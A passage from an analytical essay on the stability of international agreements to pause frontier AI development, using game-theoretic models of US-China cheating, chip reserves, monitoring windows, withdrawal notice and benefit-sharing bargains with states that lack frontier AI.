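Cheaper monitoring, a faster response, and a verified commitment by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader all help the agreement last. The commitment makes a joint pause safer and raises R from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
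| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In Gan's model, the pause is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8, a party that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. The model stops applying at that point, but this does not mean that cooperation fails then.

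These dates depend on inputs that Gan chose. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he also invented the cost of monitoring. He simply assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

How long the agreement lasts depends on how dangerous a race would be. The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's own simulation gives 80 percent. At that level of risk, a betrayed leader would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to race in response is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4. In a version where racing carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries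 gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts 0.1 months.

Gan also counts the leader as defeated when the follower overtakes its halted AI. Yet in his calibration, a leader that waited for the scheduled restart would still reach the most advanced level first. His dates matter only if a temporary lead is very valuable, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

As long as computing power grows during a pause, a cheater needs less and less time. This general pattern seems more reliable than any of the dates. Plan A's pause would last five years, so monitoring that is adequate in the first year may not be adequate in the last.

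### Chips that help both the victim and the cheat

A reserve of idle chips is another hedge that would also help a country cheat. Gan does not consider such reserves, but his catch-up times allow a rough test. In his model, doubling the follower's research computing power has the same effect as six months of growth, and quadrupling it has the same effect as a year.

Suppose a leader without a reserve needs two months to restart, and a leader with one can restart at once.

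| Reserve | Leader's restart time | Follower's catch-up time | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Doubles each side's research computing | 0 | 10.25 months | 10.25 months |
| Quadruples each side's research computing | 0 | 8.61 months | 8.61 months |
| Held jointly and released to the victim after a month | 1 month | 12 months | 11 months |

The smaller national reserve helps very slightly, while the larger one does more harm than good. A reserve is useful only if it shortens the victim's response time more than it shortens the cheat's catch-up time. A small reserve that is ready for immediate use is therefore better than a large one. In Gan's calibration, the leader can stay ahead by using less than 1 percent of its computing power for research, so it hardly needs a large reserve after a prompt restart.

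Giving up all the chips on one side would be worse. If the leader first had to spend four months building a data centre, the agreement in Gan's example would last only about four months. If both sides had to build data centres and took equally long, the delays would cancel out, as they did in nuclear rearmament.

The countries could also stop adding chips during the pause. Under Gan's equations, the follower would then need about 15 months to catch up, no matter when it cheated. The next table compares this with other arrangements. The figures for the growing stock and the starting figure for slower diffusion are Gan's, and the rest come from applying his equations to cases he does not cover.

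| Arrangement | Window at the start | Window at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing national stocks | 12 months | 5.7 months |
| Frozen national stocks | 15 months | 15 months |
| Frozen national stocks, with new chips in a joint reserve released after a month | 14 months | 14 months |
| Growing national stocks, with diffusion half as fast | 14.9 months | 6.5 months |

Freezing the stock of chips looks like by far the best way to preserve time to respond, but it would be expensive because it would also prevent companies from adding chips to serve customers. Nor would it stop methods from improving. If better methods cut computing needs threefold a year and a secret project could use them, the effect would be close to that of Gan's fourfold annual growth in computing power. A chip freeze therefore works much better alongside research limits like MIRI's.

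Plan A's openness, by contrast, would help a follower catch up. If public research doubled the rate of diffusion, a follower would catch up with a halted leader in about 9 months instead of 12. But openness might also reveal cheating sooner, which the calculation leaves out.

A joint reserve could let customers use new chips without giving either government control of them. But it would be hard to decide when to release the chips to a victim of cheating. The Executive Council that MIRI proposes would at first consist of only the United States and China and would act by consensus, so a country accused of cheating could veto the release. Like an escrow account, a joint reserve would therefore need an independent judge and a safe location.

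The leader could instead rely on its lead in capability and try to widen it by guarding its methods. As the last row of the table shows, guarding them protects the leader well at the start but adds less than a month by month 24, when the follower no longer depends much on copying.

A lead can also make the follower less willing to sign an agreement. In Gan's main example, each country expects half the control over the outcome of a race. If the leader instead expects 60 percent and the follower 40, the follower gains less from a joint pause and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. Astral Codex Ten, however, argues that China has reason to accept Plan A because it is behind and would welcome an enforced tie.

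### How soon inspectors would notice

Gan uses one average detection rate, but some kinds of cheating would be much easier to detect than others. Expelling inspectors would be obvious at once, and inspectors might quickly notice a forbidden training run in a monitored data centre if their equipment worked. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for monitoring chips under Plan A to take one or two years to develop. MIRI's draft would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

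Secret facilities would be harder to find, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records, electricity use and other evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

Gan's equations give a shorter time, partly because the task they describe is easier. A follower using 1.5 percent of its normal research computing power would need about 24 months to catch up with the halted leader at the start of the pause, and about 16 months two years later. These times are probably too short, because copying requires no computing power in Gan's model, but they are still far longer than the 6.89 months his agreement requires.

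If inspectors can find nearly all the chips, hidden data centres are a smaller danger than known ones. A government could take back a known data centre in a day. Monitoring would reveal this immediately, but the other government would still have to respond before the cheating government's much larger stock of chips gave it a decisive lead.

### Leaving with notice

A country may also want to leave openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that they mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early, and that none specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should end.

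For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

He bases the four months on how fast someone could build a data centre. A country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the largest training run the agreement allows, and start building a facility for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when building began could be free to act by the time it ended. The fastest planned gigawatt-sized data centre would take 12 months. Four months is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements.

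This reasoning fits an outsider that has to build from scratch better than it fits the United States and China, which would already have data centres full of chips. If either country gave four months' notice and honoured it, the other could use that time to prepare. But a government planning to cheat would not give notice, and the other country could not safely wait four months to respond. With a four-month delay, the agreement in Gan's example would stop being useful at about month 4. Countries should therefore be free to restart as soon as a judge confirms a breach, and the notice period should apply only to withdrawal for other reasons.

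Finke warns that if the agreement has a fixed end date, AI developers who expect it to lapse could use the final months to prepare for a burst of development. They might buy chips, hire researchers and plan large training runs without breaking any rule. Each side would see the other preparing and have more reason to do the same.

### One decision from a faster race

A country that keeps its chips during a pause can restart quickly, and so can a rival that keeps its own. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if Plan A broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never tried it. They would have more chips than before and AIs as capable as the best human experts, so one government's decision could set off very rapid progress.

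How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Forethought points out that if the ordinary race were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were only 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented very rapid progress, the agreement could create a new danger.

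The stored chips lower P, the payoff when both countries race, because a race with them would be more dangerous for everybody. That gives each government another reason to keep the agreement. But the chips may also raise T, the payoff for racing while the other country holds back, because a country that starts racing first could win before its rival reacts. The chips might therefore make the agreement less likely to fail in a confused crisis but more tempting to break deliberately.

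Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Buteau explains in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the countries would place or design their large data centres so that someone could disable or destroy the chips if the agreement collapsed. A country that cheated would then lose its chips before it could use them to take a decisive lead. This lowers T, the payoff from cheating, and a collapse of the agreement need not lead to a faster race.

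The plan works only if the victim is able and willing to act within the response window. Destroying the data centres might end services that millions of people depend on, so a government might hesitate, and a cheat might count on that. A government that wrongly believed its rival was cheating could destroy the data centres needlessly. Once the known data centres were gone, a country that had hidden even 1.5 percent of its chips could have more computing power than a rival that had hidden none.

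## Access and protection for states without frontier AI

A pause between the United States and China could also fail because a third country used the time to catch up. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) named those two as the main frontier AI states as of January 2025, but noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing the same capabilities. Such countries could ask for something in return for not developing frontier AI. Most others could not build it soon, but the leading states' use of it could still harm them.

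### What the leader can offer

A state that stays out usually needs the leader to deliver what it promised, not to stop developing AI. R is therefore the state's payoff if it stays out and the leader delivers, and S is its payoff if it stays out and the leader stops delivering. If the state builds its own frontier AI, its payoff is T if the leader still delivers and P if the leader doesn't.

| Offer | Leader delivers (R) | Leader stops (S) | State builds its own AI (T and P) |
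|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the leader's models over the internet | Rises | No change | T rises until the leader notices |
| Chips on the state's soil | Rises | Rises until the chips are out of date | Both rise |
| A copy of model weights | Rises | Rises until the model is out of date | Both rise |
| A yearly share of AI revenue | Rises | No change | T rises until the leader notices |
| Cyber defences | Rises | Rises while the defences still work | Both rise slightly |
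| A promise not to threaten its sovereignty | Rises | No change | Depends on the terms |

A single payment in advance would give the state no reason to stay out, because it could take the money and build anyway.

Cyber defence is probably the easiest of these to offer. Attacks can spread across borders, so helping other states defend themselves also protects the leading state. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the United States sharing satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space.

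### Knowledge in exchange for staying out

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, model a bargain in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the follower gives up the race. In each period:

- Each country decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
- Research may bring a discovery. It may also cause a failure that harms both countries, whichever of them was responsible.
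- Both countries learn the results, and whether a discovery has produced transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how much knowledge this will take.
- The country that is ahead decides how much knowledge to share.

Each discovery has a fixed value per period. The leader gets all of that value while it alone has the knowledge, and the two countries split the value equally once both have the knowledge. The first country to reach transformative AI gains a further amount in every later period, and the other loses.

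Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the follower does any research, they permanently go back to competing.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, research has a 40 percent chance of producing one, and the loser of the race loses 4 in every later period. Whether the bargain holds depends on how many discoveries separate the two countries.

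| Gap | Follower prefers to | Leader prefers to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 | Stay out | Share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Stay out | Keep its discoveries | Race |

The follower in this example never gives up on its own. Repeating one of the leader's discoveries is worth 0.45 a period to it, or a total of 8.55 at the example's discount rate. A 40 percent chance of that is worth 3.42, while a period of research costs 1.25, including the expected harm from the follower's own failures. Research is therefore worthwhile even for a follower with no hope of winning. Such a follower would stop only if a discovery were worth less than about 0.33 a period.

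The leader loses 0.45 a period on each discovery it shares. Sharing removes the risk of being overtaken, but that risk is small when the leader is far ahead. If losing the race reduced its payoff by only 1 a period, the leader in this example would not share, whatever the size of its lead.

Most countries without frontier AI are far behind, so the leader would have little reason to offer them this bargain. But in the model, if accidents in other countries' research would harm the leader enough, it will share knowledge to prevent that research no matter how far behind those countries are.

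### When sharing helps a future racer

Paying the follower lets the leader keep its knowledge to itself, but the gap between them then grows with every discovery. Eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, so the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point, a leader that foresees the race will stop paying earlier still, and the agreement can unravel back to the start. This is most likely when discoveries come quickly. Stafford and Trager mention access through an online interface as another way to compensate a follower without sharing knowledge, but it seems open to the same problem.

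Sharing knowledge avoids this because the follower can always resume the race from the same distance. For the same reason, a follower that breaks the agreement after ten shared discoveries is a much stronger competitor than one that took money and made no progress. Small errors in how much is shared also matter. In the example, one extra shared discovery would narrow the gap from 2 to 1, and the follower would then do better to race.

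The follower might also do research in secret. In a version of the model where only a failure reveals the secret research, the bargain can still hold if transformative AI is a long way off or failures are likely or harmful. In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. If the leader has a run of bad luck in its research, the gap can close and the agreement can collapse even if neither has cheated.

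Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected that they would get nothing in return, and the final 1968 text promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Some research that Stafford and Trager cite finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons. One of these studies also finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Both findings could be true if the help made a bomb easier to build while the treaty gave its members a reason not to build one.

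### Promises by a much stronger country

In the model, the leader stops sharing when it reaches transformative AI, which is when the follower has most to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask what the United States could credibly promise about how it would act then. They define restraint as not using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which would still allow the United States to develop AI at full speed. They want to prevent a war, since a rival that expected the United States to gain overwhelming power and use it might attack first, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange.

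A simplified version of their model shows how much a promise has to achieve. Suppose a rival would lose 10 in a war now and 100 if the United States later dominated it. It should attack if it puts the chance of domination above 10 percent. The rival might see a 50 percent chance that AI can give any country the power to dominate, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get that power, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 12 percent chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If a promise lowers the chance of use to 30 percent, the chance of domination falls to 9 percent and the rival waits. But if the rival were certain that AI can give this power and that the United States would get it, the promise would have to lower the chance of use below 10 percent.

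Such a promise is hard to make believable. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Later governments may have other aims. Spending money in advance proves little, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked. In the model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination.

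Patell and Guest suggest some measures that the United States could start soon, and think that several together might be enough:

- Keep up regular diplomacy, so that rivals can see whether American aims are changing.
- Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.
- Appoint officials with a record of restraint, and audit any use of models without these rules.
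- Tell more of Congress about secret weapons programmes that use AI, and consult it before any first strike, including a covert one.

They also describe stronger but much more speculative measures. The United States could put many of its AI chips in escrow abroad, keep using them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Or it could install devices that would disable important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if it struck first.

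Patell and Guest acknowledge that each has serious problems. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse forbidden requests reliably, or prove to a rival that no secret system exists. A dominant country might also take its chips back, as with other deposits. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to the speculative measures today, and they are not sure that it should.

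The promise is meant for rivals that might otherwise attack. A small state with no frontier AI usually can't threaten a war, so the United States has less reason to reassure it. Some of the measures would protect it anyway, since a duty to consult Congress before a first strike could apply whatever the target. Otherwise it would have to rely on a stronger country's word, much like South Korea or Ukraine.

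A small state that hosted the leader's chips could withhold access to them, but the leader may not want it to have that power. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in computing power.

### Access as a reward for membership

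In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and prevent non-members from obtaining dangerous systems. Members could receive subsidised models, computing capacity to run them, technical training or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

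O'Keefe worries that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received, so he wants benefits that help the recipient but don't reward defection. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, the follower's ability to race makes the leader keep its word. A follower that could never race again would depend on the leader's goodwill, or on other members of the agreement to enforce the leader's promise.

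Under O'Keefe's agreement, the leader has other reasons to share, which matter more for distant followers. Shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, win support for the rules, and compete with technology offers from China. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further by proposing a single international project to build advanced AI, with a moratorium elsewhere. Only selected experts would take part in the research, but every country that signed would share the benefits.

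Most existing offers of AI access seek something other than a promise to forgo frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues cite China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which promises help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products, and an American partnership that pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries. They describe both as possible ways to win partners and don't mention recipients promising to forgo frontier AI in return.

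Chip exports come closer to a bargain. Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing what should replace the Biden administration's export rule, recommended sorting countries into tiers, cracking down on smuggling to China, and using chips as leverage in deals with countries that might side with either the United States or China. A buyer that promises to prevent smuggling accepts a condition but can still try to build frontier AI. CNAS also advised the American government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. Some countries might then forgo frontier AI without having promised to.

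A bargain that depends on states staying out of frontier AI development would need an explicit limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs, and a way to check compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar bargain, in which only countries that met international safety standards could buy large numbers of the most advanced chips. Those countries could still train frontier models if they did so safely.

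### If the leader withdraws access

The main objection to all these offers is that the leader can stop delivering once the other state has fallen behind. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country counting on the benefits could then be worse off than if it had never received them.

Suppose a state gets a payoff of 4 if it builds its own AI, 7 if it doesn't build and keeps access to the leader's models, and 0 if it doesn't build and loses access. It should refrain from building only if it is at least 57 percent sure that access will continue. Chips and model weights on its own soil might still be worth 2 after a cut-off, but they might also help it build its own AI.

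| What the state receives | S | T and P | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online access only | 0 | 4 | 57% |
| Local chips and weights that don't help it build frontier AI | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| Local chips and weights that add 1.5 to the payoff from building | 2 | 5.5 | 70% |

In this example, local chips and weights make staying out safer if they add less than about 0.9 to the payoff from building. One way to keep the increase small is to limit how fast the chips can exchange data with each other. A state could then run existing models on them but would struggle to combine them into a cluster for frontier training.

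The protection wouldn't last long, because chips and models go out of date. If the leader's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumed for a pause, a state that had a tenth of the leader's computing power at the cut-off would have less than 1 percent two years later. Its hospitals and offices could keep using what it had, but the chips would be little help against a hostile leader with much better AI.

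The leader might also be able to switch off chips it had already delivered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps sending them signed certificates. This would discourage smuggling, but if only the leader could issue the certificates, it could cut off local chips as well as online access. Several countries could control the certificates jointly so that no single government could cut a state off.

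A state could also keep its own researchers at work. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement might allow research in related areas that stayed well short of the forbidden breakthrough. The state would then have people who could resume frontier work if the leader broke its promise, though they would need chips. A second supplier would also help, since a country that could turn to either the United States or China would lose less if one of them cut it off. But if those two agreed to pause together and limit what other countries could build, they might also agree on whom to cut off.
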